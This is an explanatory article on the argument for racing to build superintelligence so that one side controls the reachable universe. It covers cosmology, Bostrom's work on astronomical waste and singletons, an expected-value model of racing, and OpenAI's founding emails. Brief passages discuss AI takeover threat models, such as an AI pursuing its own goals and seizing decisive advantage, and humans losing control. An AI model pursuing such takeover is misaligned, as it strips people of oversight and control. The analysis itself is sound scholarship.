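# Racing to AGI to control the long-term future: the winner-takes-the-lightcone argument

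## Cosmic stakes and decisive advantage: the two ideas behind the argument

The winner-takes-the-lightcone argument is a case for racing to build advanced artificial intelligence. Its proponents reason that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field, may gain permanent control of the world, so the right people have to build it before the wrong ones do. They usually treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, as a step toward superintelligence. In the strongest version of the argument, the winner could also control every star and galaxy that humanity's descendants could still reach, which makes almost any downside of racing today look small by comparison.

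Many people who want their company or country to lead in AI never claim that the winner could control the long-term future. That stronger argument depends on two separate ideas: that nearly all possible value lies in the far future, and that a single group could end up controlling it. Both ideas owe much of their present form to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did not originally present them as a reason to hurry.

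### How much is still within reach

Nothing travels faster than light, so any event can influence only a limited region of space and time, which physicists call its future light cone. In debates about AI, "the lightcone" usually means our own, the part of the universe that people starting from Earth could still reach or affect.

That part is finite because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between grows too quickly. The observable universe, everything whose light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Since volume scales with the cube of the radius, and (16.5 / 46.4)³ is about 0.045, less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle see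 today are still reachable. Ord estimates that this is roughly 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same boundary as a redshift of about 1.8 and notes that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image already lie beyond it.

These are upper limits. A civilisation whose ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the volume. The calculation also assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion keeps a constant density. The measurements fit that model well, but Ord says they are not conclusive, and if the expansion turned out not to accelerate, there would be no fixed boundary.

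The reachable region is shrinking by about three galaxies a year. Ord asks whether this is "cause to rush" and answers, "Not really." Three galaxies out of 20 billion is about one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the total, and losing 1% would take 50 million years. If a year's delay raised the chance of a successful start by even one part in five billion, that would make up for the loss. Ord (2020) had already rejected a "grand strategy of haste" on the same grounds in *The precipice*, his book on existential risk.

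### Lives lost per second, and the case for caution

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) proposed measuring the moral stakes of colonising galaxies by counting the worthwhile lives their resources could support. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to contain 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in colonising the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom rounds this to about 10²⁹ lives per second, though a century has some three billion seconds, which puts the figure nearer 3 × 10²⁸.

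Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would have a life worth counting can use Bostrom's second estimate, which includes only biological people and assumes ten billion of them around an average star. The loss is then more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives per second. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but the difference matters little to Bostrom because both are enormous. Both would be far higher for Ord's reachable universe, which holds at least a hundred million times as many stars as the supercluster Bostrom used. He kept to the smaller region partly because, in a larger one, it is harder to be confident that no other civilisation will have got there first.

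Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing the relevant technology sooner. If each second of delay means that many lives are lost, bringing the technology forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But a delay only postpones the start of a future that could last for billions of years, while extinction eliminates all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so by his reckoning, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's figure of 50 million years for a 1% loss measures the shrinking of reachable space instead, but it supports the same conclusion. Nobody could deliberately cause a delay close to either length.

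Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, to minimise existential risk. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that either wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtails its potential.

Writers often fail to distinguish the loss from starting late from the loss from never starting or starting badly. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* suggests using "astronomical waste" only for the loss from delay and "astronomical stakes" for the rest. Astronomical stakes is then the claim that nearly all possible value lies in the far future, because so many people could live then. The claim is moral as well as physical, since it assumes that a good life counts for no less because there are many others, and that it does not lose most of its value by being far in the future. Bostrom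 argues that one can relax both assumptions a fair amount, and also count goods such as friendship or beauty, without changing the conclusion.

"Person-affecting" views do challenge this. They hold that only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters, so the loss of merely possible people is no loss. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to hurry, because people alive today will die of old age unless advanced technology arrives in time to save them. Bostrom granted the point in 2003 and has since worked it out at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to risk surgery. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a summary of that work, launching superintelligence could raise the life expectancy of existing people even if the chance of extinction were as high as 97%, and the best delay is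 usually months or a few years. This reasoning has nothing to do with rivals, since a developer with no competitors would face the same calculation, and it leaves out the far future that the lightcone argument is about.

### From the intelligence explosion to a single ruler

The second idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was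 docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes this condition when it quotes the passage.

Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". But his reasoning involves only humanity and the machine, with no competition between groups of humans. In an earlier version, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), the outcome is either utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handle their new role. The idea that an intelligence explosion might put one group of humans permanently above the others came later.

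That could lead to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be, for example, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few ground rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton of some kind. One route he mentions is a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology that gives one agency a decisive lead, which it then uses to stop anyone else from catching up.

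*Superintelligence* gave that kind of lead its current name, "decisive strategic advantage". The term means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to the opposition, so a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may also have to be safe from attack, now and in the future. For example, a state with a large nuclear arsenal can devastate its enemies without being able to govern them.

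In the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whether one AI project gets that far ahead depends on how long the climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes, compared with how far the runner-up lags behind. Suppose the runner-up is six months behind. If the climb takes three weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If it takes ten years, the two projects spend nearly all of that time climbing together, and the leader at any moment is only somewhat better. According to *Superintelligence*, a head start of months could be enough.

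Much therefore depends on how fast the AI improves. Bostrom models this speed as effort divided by difficulty, which he calls "optimization power" and "recalcitrance". Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, explains that growth could become explosive after a "crossover point", when the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do. After that point, each gain in ability also increases the effort going into the next one. This is Good's loop again, but here it has started in one project and not yet in the others.

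Brundage thought the book had shown that this possibility was worth taking seriously but had "hardly" settled whether it would happen. He reports an objection to the single-project premise from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate good modules, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world combined. Similar doubts came up in *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter. Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. The group also discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become some 10,000 times more productive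 to outcompete everyone else. One participant thought this too demanding, because a project could aim at the world's armies and leave most of the economy alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, though he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could be decisive.

Later users of the argument tend to overlook the difference between an AI taking over the world and people using an AI to do so. After 1945 the United States alone had the atomic bomb, and it did not take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* relays Bostrom's explanation that an AI might behave differently because much of what holds people back from exploiting such a lead does not apply to an artificial system. Most people, for example, would not stake everything they own on an even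 chance of doubling it, but a machine might. This is a reason to expect a takeover by an AI that acts on its own goals, but a company or government in control of an obedient AI would still consist of people, with the usual fear of losing what they have. To conclude from Bostrom's chapter that a human winner would take over the world, one has to add that the winner would be willing to do it, or that its advantage would be so large that it had nothing left to fear.

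### What happens when the two ideas meet

Earth is the only place from which humanity can set out for the rest of the reachable universe. If one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, forms a singleton and stays in power, it also decides who sets out and for what purpose. On this argument, whoever develops superintelligence first would then determine how 20 billion galaxies are used.

The words "stays in power" also imply lock-in, a state in which values or institutions persist for an extremely long time because nothing can change them. Bostrom writes in his note on singletons that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed far enough to prevent internal challenges. Even perfect policing of the Earth would not be enough for the cosmic version of the argument. Ord calculates that a ship travelling more than about 8.2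 billion light years out could never return or get a message home. That distance is half the radius of the reachable universe, so seven-eighths of the volume lies beyond it. A winner could control settlements there only by building its values into whatever it sent, and those values would have to survive for billions of years without drifting, a problem that Ord expects any such civilisation to face.

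The combination also explains how a paper in favour of caution came to support a race. Bostrom argued in 2003 that speed hardly matters and the risk of permanent failure matters enormously. But if the first developer takes everything, a cruel or narrow-minded winner could rule with no possibility of reform. That would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, which meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Beating such a developer then becomes a way to reduce existential risk, and the paper's reasons for putting safety first become reasons for putting winning first. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes the national version of this argument, in which the United States has to build sufficiently powerful AI before its rivals, above all China, if it wants a future in line with its values.

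Bostrom himself drew a different conclusion from his work on singletons. In a 2005 note, he wrote that a good singleton could help prevent a single state, elite group or individual from using superintelligence to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. He suggested that an order set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. *Superintelligence* includes a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

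Even if the winner takes all, the reason to hurry is to finish ahead of rivals, and the date itself hardly matters. If every developer in the world stopped for ten years, the loss by Ord's figures would be about one part in 500 million of the reachable universe, which a minute improvement in safety would outweigh. But if one developer stopped alone while a worse one carried on, nearly everything could be lost on this premise.

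## The argument premise by premise, with a worked calculation

The argument for racing, which claims that a developer who stopped alone could lose nearly everything, has six premises. In these premises, "our side" can mean a company, a country or an alliance.

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, whatever our side does.
2. Whoever has it first can gain lasting control of the world.
3. Control of Earth brings control of the lightcone.
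4. A future under our side's control would be much better than one under the rival's.
5. Racing raises our side's chance of being first.
6. The safety that racing costs is worth less than that gain.

The conclusion is that our side should race.

### Where each premise can fail

Someone who fears that a rival will build a machine that seizes the world and annihilates humanity can either build a machine that seizes control earlier without destroying anyone, or try to prevent anyone from building such machines. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thought the second option deserved at least some consideration, but Premise 1 rules it out.

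Premise 2 is false of most inventions. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Even if AI is different, reaching AGI first does not by itself give the winner lasting control. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what people who expect to reach AGI a year or two before China would do next, since China will catch up if they do nothing with their lead.

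Premise 3 also faces the difficulty of governing settlements that are too far away to ever send a message home. Premise 4 compares two futures controlled by humans and omits the possibility that neither side controls the AI.

A side that is far ahead may gain little by hurrying, so premise 5 is less obvious than it sounds. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American computing power at ten times China's in late 2025 and argued that safety rules would barely change who wins.

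On premise 6, the fact that everyone is racing is poor evidence that racing benefits them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good for the people doing it, even if they are selfish. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a formal model in which firms race once the number of competitors passes a critical level, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. *Against racing to AGI* disputes both premises 2 and 6. It questions whether the winner could dominate the losers completely, and argues that international cooperation would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

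The LessWrong post *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the American version of the argument into four theses:

- The theoretical thesis is that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- The beneficial hegemony thesis is that it would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to get that advantage first.
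- The practical thesis is that the United States can build such an AI in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment.
- The race optimality thesis is that trying to build it is the best way to make American values dominate the future, even if the attempt provokes a hostile reaction.

Beneficial hegemony is premise 4 with the United States as "our side". The theoretical and practical theses together cover most of premise 2, and race optimality combines premises 5 and 6. According to Mateusz, people usually argue about race optimality and give less attention to the other three.

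None of the four theses mentions the lightcone. The phrases Mateusz quotes from two prominent advocates of an American or democratic lead don't mention it either, and they don't commit either man to premise 3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, writes of "decisive economic and military advantage".

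The race optimality thesis compares the United States after a race with the United States after some other policy, which is easy to miss in the six premises. Finishing ahead of China is not enough to make racing optimal, because the winner of an arms race can still be worse off than if it had not raced.

### A simple model

The premises involve probabilities and degrees, so a small model helps show how they interact. Its numbers are invented for illustration only.

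Expected value = V × a × [d(p + (1 − p)r) + (1 − d)s]

- V is the size of the stake, meaning the value of a future under our side's control.
- a is the chance that the AI stays under human control.
- d is the chance that the first developer gains lasting control of the world.
- p is the chance that our side is first.
- r is the worth of a future under the rival's control, where ours counts as 1.
- s is the worth, on the same scale, of a future in which nobody gains control.

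If the first developer takes over, the outcome is worth 1 if that developer is our side, which has probability p, and r if it is not. If nobody takes over, the outcome is worth s. We multiply all of this by a to account for the chance that humans lose control of the AI, an outcome worth 0. Real outcomes are less clear-cut, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that, in a similar model, any more graded set of outcomes can be replaced by some single probability of a very good or catastrophic result without changing the conclusions.

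Now suppose that racing raises our side's chance of winning (p) from 0.70 to 0.85, but lowers the chance that whichever side wins keeps control of the AI (a) from 0.80 to 0.75. If the winner is sure to take over (d = 1) and the rival's future is half as good as ours (r = 0.5), not racing is worth 0.80 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5), or 0.680 of V. Racing is worth slightly more, at 0.75 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5), or 0.694 of V. The table adds two cases with the same changes in p and a.

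| Assumption | d | r | s | Without racing | With racing | Largest fall in a that racing could bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes all; the rival's future is half as good as ours | 1 | 0.5 | not needed | 0.680 | 0.694 | 6.5 points |
| The winner takes all; the rival's future is nearly as good as ours | 1 | 0.8 | not needed | 0.752 | 0.728 | 2.5 points |
| Probably nobody takes all | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.649 | 1.4 points |

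The last column gives the drop in a, in percentage points, at which racing breaks even. It equals the starting value of a times the gain in p times d(1 − r), divided by the value of the square bracket when our side races. With r at 0.5 and d at 1, that is 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.5 / 0.925, or about 0.065 (6.5 points). Racing in the example lowers a by 5 points, so it is worthwhile only in the top row.

The term d(1 − r), which measures how much it matters who comes first, explains the pattern. If the rival's future is nearly as good as ours, or if coming first seldom leads to lasting control, we gain little by winning but still lose everything if we lose control of the AI.

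Doubts about d do not raise a. Mateusz makes the same point, arguing that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation and still be unable to reliably reshape the world in favour of one country.

### How bad is losing to the rival?

The variable r measures the value of the rival's future on a scale where 0 is a loss of human control and 1 is victory. An r of 0.5 therefore means that defeat is halfway between victory and that catastrophe.

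*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a different zero point. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and, in a winner-takes-all race, the value of safe defeat at 0. It measures the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, relative to a safe win, and lets C exceed 1 because extinction could be a greater loss than any strategic gain. If loss of control is worth −C, rescaling so that loss of control is 0 and a safe win is still 1 gives r = C / (1 + C). A C of 1 then corresponds to the 0.5 in the table, and a C of 4 to the 0.8. The worse loss of control seems compared with defeat, the closer r is to 1 and the weaker the case for racing.

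At r = 0, defeat is as bad as losing control to the AI. With d at 1 and the same gain in p, racing would then be worthwhile for a fall in a of up to 14 points. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also treats the two outcomes as equally bad in its model, but lists this as an important limitation because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. It adds that correcting this could sometimes make defection more tempting. If the alternative to racing is shared restraint that protects everyone from conquest, a milder defeat means a state has less to lose by racing.

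A negative r means the rival future is worse than nothing, such as a permanent tyranny in which most lives are miserable. At r = −1 and d = 1, not racing is worth 0.320 and racing is worth 0.525. Racing would still be worth more than not racing if it cut the chance of keeping control from 80% to 46%.

If r is below about −2.3, not racing is worth less than certain extinction, which is valued at 0. At r = −3, for example, not racing is worth −0.160. Anyone who holds that view should accept any risk from the AI in order to beat the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning similar to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If officials really believe that r is strongly negative, their conclusion follows from the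 arithmetic, and an opponent would have to persuade them that the rival's future is not that bad.

### Careless rivals and the alternative to racing

The formula gives both sides the same chance of keeping the AI under control, which leaves out one of the most common reasons for racing. An essay in TIME describes the worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. Suppose that our side keeps control with a probability of 0.80 if it wins, that the rival does so with a probability of only 0.60, and that racing lowers both probabilities by 0.05. With d at 1 and r at 0.8, the formula previously gave 0.752 without racing and 0.728 with it. It now gives 0.704 without racing and 0.7035 with it, so the two options are almost equal. Before any racing, the rival's carelessness has the same effect here as worse values that lower r from 0.8 to 0.6.

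This adjustment helps only a side that is more careful and stays more careful while it races. If racing lowered our figure to the rival's 0.60 and left the rival's unchanged, racing would be worth about 0.58, far below the 0.704 for holding back.

The result also depends on what our side would do instead of racing. In the table, it keeps competing, but more slowly, and still has a 70% chance of winning. Opponents of a pause often imagine one side stopping while its rival continues. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If stopping reduced p to zero, then with d at 1, r at 0.5 and a still at 0.80, not racing would be worth only 0.400. Racing would remain the better choice unless it lowered a by more than 37 points.

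But the table also assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival speeds up too and p falls back to 0.70, our side has given up some safety without raising p. With r at 0.5, the value drops from 0.680 to 0.638. If both sides agreed to slow down instead, p might stay at 0.70 while a rose to, say, 0.90, and the value would be 0.765. An advocate who compares racing with surrender and a critic who compares it with an agreement can therefore accept the same values for r and d and still reach opposite conclusions.

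### Why the size of the cosmos cancels out

None of these comparisons needed a value for V. Racing is better when V × 0.694 exceeds V × 0.680, and dividing both sides by V leaves the same inequality whether the prize is one planet or 20 billion galaxies. Premise 3, which gives the lightcone argument its name, therefore makes no difference to the choice between racing and caution, and that choice depends on the other premises.

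The reason is that an AI catastrophe destroys the same prize that the racers are trying to win. A model that treats catastrophe as a fixed cost behaves differently. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, consider two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the other country does, when

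(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose x is 0.35, the prize gap A − B is 10, and c is 2. The left side is 1.5, which is less than c, so neither country gains by breaking away from a shared baseline. If the gap grows a thousandfold and c stays at 2, the left side becomes 1,500 and both accelerate. By this calculation, a large enough prize justifies any fixed risk.

But Abraham and colleagues include uncontrolled AGI in c, along with misuse and war between great powers. If losing control of AGI would mean losing humanity's whole future, that part of c has to grow with the prize. Multiplying that part by a thousand too makes the inequality fail again. Counting the long-term future in the value of winning but not in the loss from extinction biases the calculation towards racing.

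V does matter when the cost on the other side is an ordinary one, such as money, a broken law or a war that humanity survives. In the top row of the table, racing is ahead by 0.01375 of V. If V were only the lives of the eight billion people alive today, that would be 110 million lives, and a war that killed more people would outweigh it. If V is instead the 10³⁸ simulated lives that Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* assigns to a single century in the Virgo Supercluster, the advantage is more than 10³⁶ lives. No war that left humanity alive could then outweigh it. (A war that might end civilisation would reduce the chance of having any future at all, so V would cancel again.)

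In this sense, cosmic stakes make almost any present downside of racing look small, but they do the same for the downsides of caution. In the row where r is 0.8, holding back is ahead by about 0.025 of V, so a believer in cosmic stakes should accept almost any financial or political sacrifice to hold back.

The wider universe can still affect the choice indirectly. Someone who expected a rival regime to stay on Earth forever while our side settled the galaxies would set r close to zero. But that expectation needs evidence about the rival, and the size of the universe is not such evidence.

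### The objection from tiny probabilities

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies an enormous payoff by a small probability. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is one in ten quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

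Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly where Pascal goes wrong. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks sensible. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person almost certainly dies.

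According to Beckstead and Thomas, every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive implications. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure good for a minute chance of a vast one. A timid theory at some point rules out taking a slightly greater risk, however much better the payoff becomes. Any other theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes an alternative to ranking options by expected value, particularly for cases involving tiny chances of astronomical payoffs.

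Defenders of cosmic stakes can reply that they are not relying on a tiny probability. In the worked cases, racing raises the chance of coming first by 15 percentage points. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which gives priority to effects on the far future, regards the objection as one of the most plausible threats to its position but tentatively gives the same kind of reply. People sensibly wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, or a seat belt for a 500-mile drive, to reduce a risk of death of about one in a million. The paper estimates that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which is at least ten times greater.

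The reply is weaker for an individual. On the same figures, a donor who gives $10,000 changes the odds by one in ten billion, and people take few everyday precautions for a chance that small. A comment under *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* answers that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar changes the probability of success only slightly. By this reasoning, Pascal's problem would arise only if the whole effort were very unlikely to succeed. In any case, a government or leading AI company deciding whether to race is choosing for a large part of the effort.

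The mugger also offers a vast payoff only for handing over the wallet, whereas racing and caution could each bring one. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) defends a related "many muggers" response, in which refusing this mugger might bring an equally vast reward from another source, so one can discount his offer. The rewards of refusing to race are less speculative, since holding back raises the chance of keeping control of the AI.

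The objection is strong again against anyone who thinks lasting control is extremely unlikely but wants to race because the prize would be so large. Suppose d is one in a thousand and everything else is as in the bottom row of the table. Racing is then worthwhile only if it lowers a by no more than about 0.007 percentage points, or one chance in 14,000. Increasing V cannot raise that limit, because it multiplies the value of a small chance of lasting control and the loss from an AI catastrophe by the same factor.

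## AI company founders: build it first so that no one worse does

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", according to *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Internal Tech Emails' selection from court records. That December Altman and Musk launched OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

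Altman's email relies on two premises of the racing argument, that somebody will build the technology regardless and that the likely winner is worse than the alternative, but he defended neither. Musk explained his distrust of Google in April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page had predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult. He also testified, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "there was no counterbalance". Page's views would be a reason to want Google in particular to lose, while the lack of a counterbalance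 would be a worry about any company that far ahead, however decent its leaders.

### Five people to decide

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June 2015. The project would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", by which he meant a distributed future, the kind he thought safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

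Under this plan, many people could use AI but very few would control it. If the first general AI brought a decisive strategic advantage, those five would have come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense. OpenAI's founders didn't intend to give everything away, either. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its leading scientist, wrote to the others that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building it. He worried that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware might otherwise use that science to build an unsafe AI. That March, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, argued more hopefully that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

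The rival OpenAI's founders feared most was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He was replying to Brockman, who had asked what to offer recruits. Musk told him to go higher, because DeepMind would beat them unless they hired the best people in the world. OpenAI had been competing with DeepMind on pay since the day it launched, when Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year after hearing that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff huge counteroffers.

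### The warning about an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 the founders thought they needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, and discussed a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority stake. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, leaving him with a quarter of the influence.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they argued that it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, especially when they could design one that prevented that. Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He left the board in February 2018.

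Altman told the jury at the trial that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). He also testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen if Musk died while in control, Musk said that control might pass to his children. Altman said they had started OpenAI partly because they thought AGI could not be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Each side accuses the other of having sought control, so both men have an interest in how this history is told. The 2017 emails were not written for a jury, which makes them better evidence than either man's testimony.

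In May 2026 the jury found unanimously, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and DW reports that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jurors therefore never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had misused his donations or broken promises to him. PBS reports that Musk vowed to appeal.

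Sutskever and Brockman's objection applies whether or not Musk is worse than Hassabis. If AGI gives its owner lasting control, "the right person must get there first" is a dangerous rule even for someone who has found the right person, because that person may change their mind, or die and leave the company to an heir. In a blog post shortly before the trial, Altman (2026) compared the idea of "being the one to control AGI" to Tolkien's ring of power and said it "makes people do crazy things". To keep anyone from having the ring, he proposed sharing the technology widely and keeping democratic governments more powerful than companies.

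OpenAI's safeguard against a dictator was a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Board member Helen Toner testified that the reasons included his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman disputes this and told the jury he is honest. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Sutskever said he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had disagreed with Musk's claim that the co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave, but in 2023 the employees' threat to leave proved stronger than the board's authority.

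### The cap on profits

Musk's departure left OpenAI short of money. OpenAI (2019) responded by creating a "capped-profit" company, which could take investment while the nonprofit kept control. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. If they had invested $1 billion and it returned $10 trillion, they would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received $9.9 trillion.

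This cap would hardly matter for an ordinary start-up, since very few investments return a hundredfold. It makes sense only if AGI might be worth far more than any company has ever earned, and OpenAI wrote that success would probably create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. If a single company could capture a large share of all future wealth, ordinary shares would give that wealth to its early investors, which the cap was meant to prevent. The cap did not determine who would control the AGI, which remained the board's decision.

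Altman has discussed colonising the light cone with people at OpenAI, according to one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. In a 2025 essay, he imagined people starting to colonise space by about 2035. In both cases space is somewhere for humanity to go, not a prize for whoever builds AGI first. The emails in which he and his co-founders argued for building AGI are about power on Earth.

OpenAI has since removed its profit cap. Altman wrote to staff in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many great AGI companies. That October, OpenAI, then valued at $500 billion, completed its restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Investors could now hold ordinary equity (EnterpriseAM, 2025). The nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above the cap for about a quarter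 of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value rose enough.

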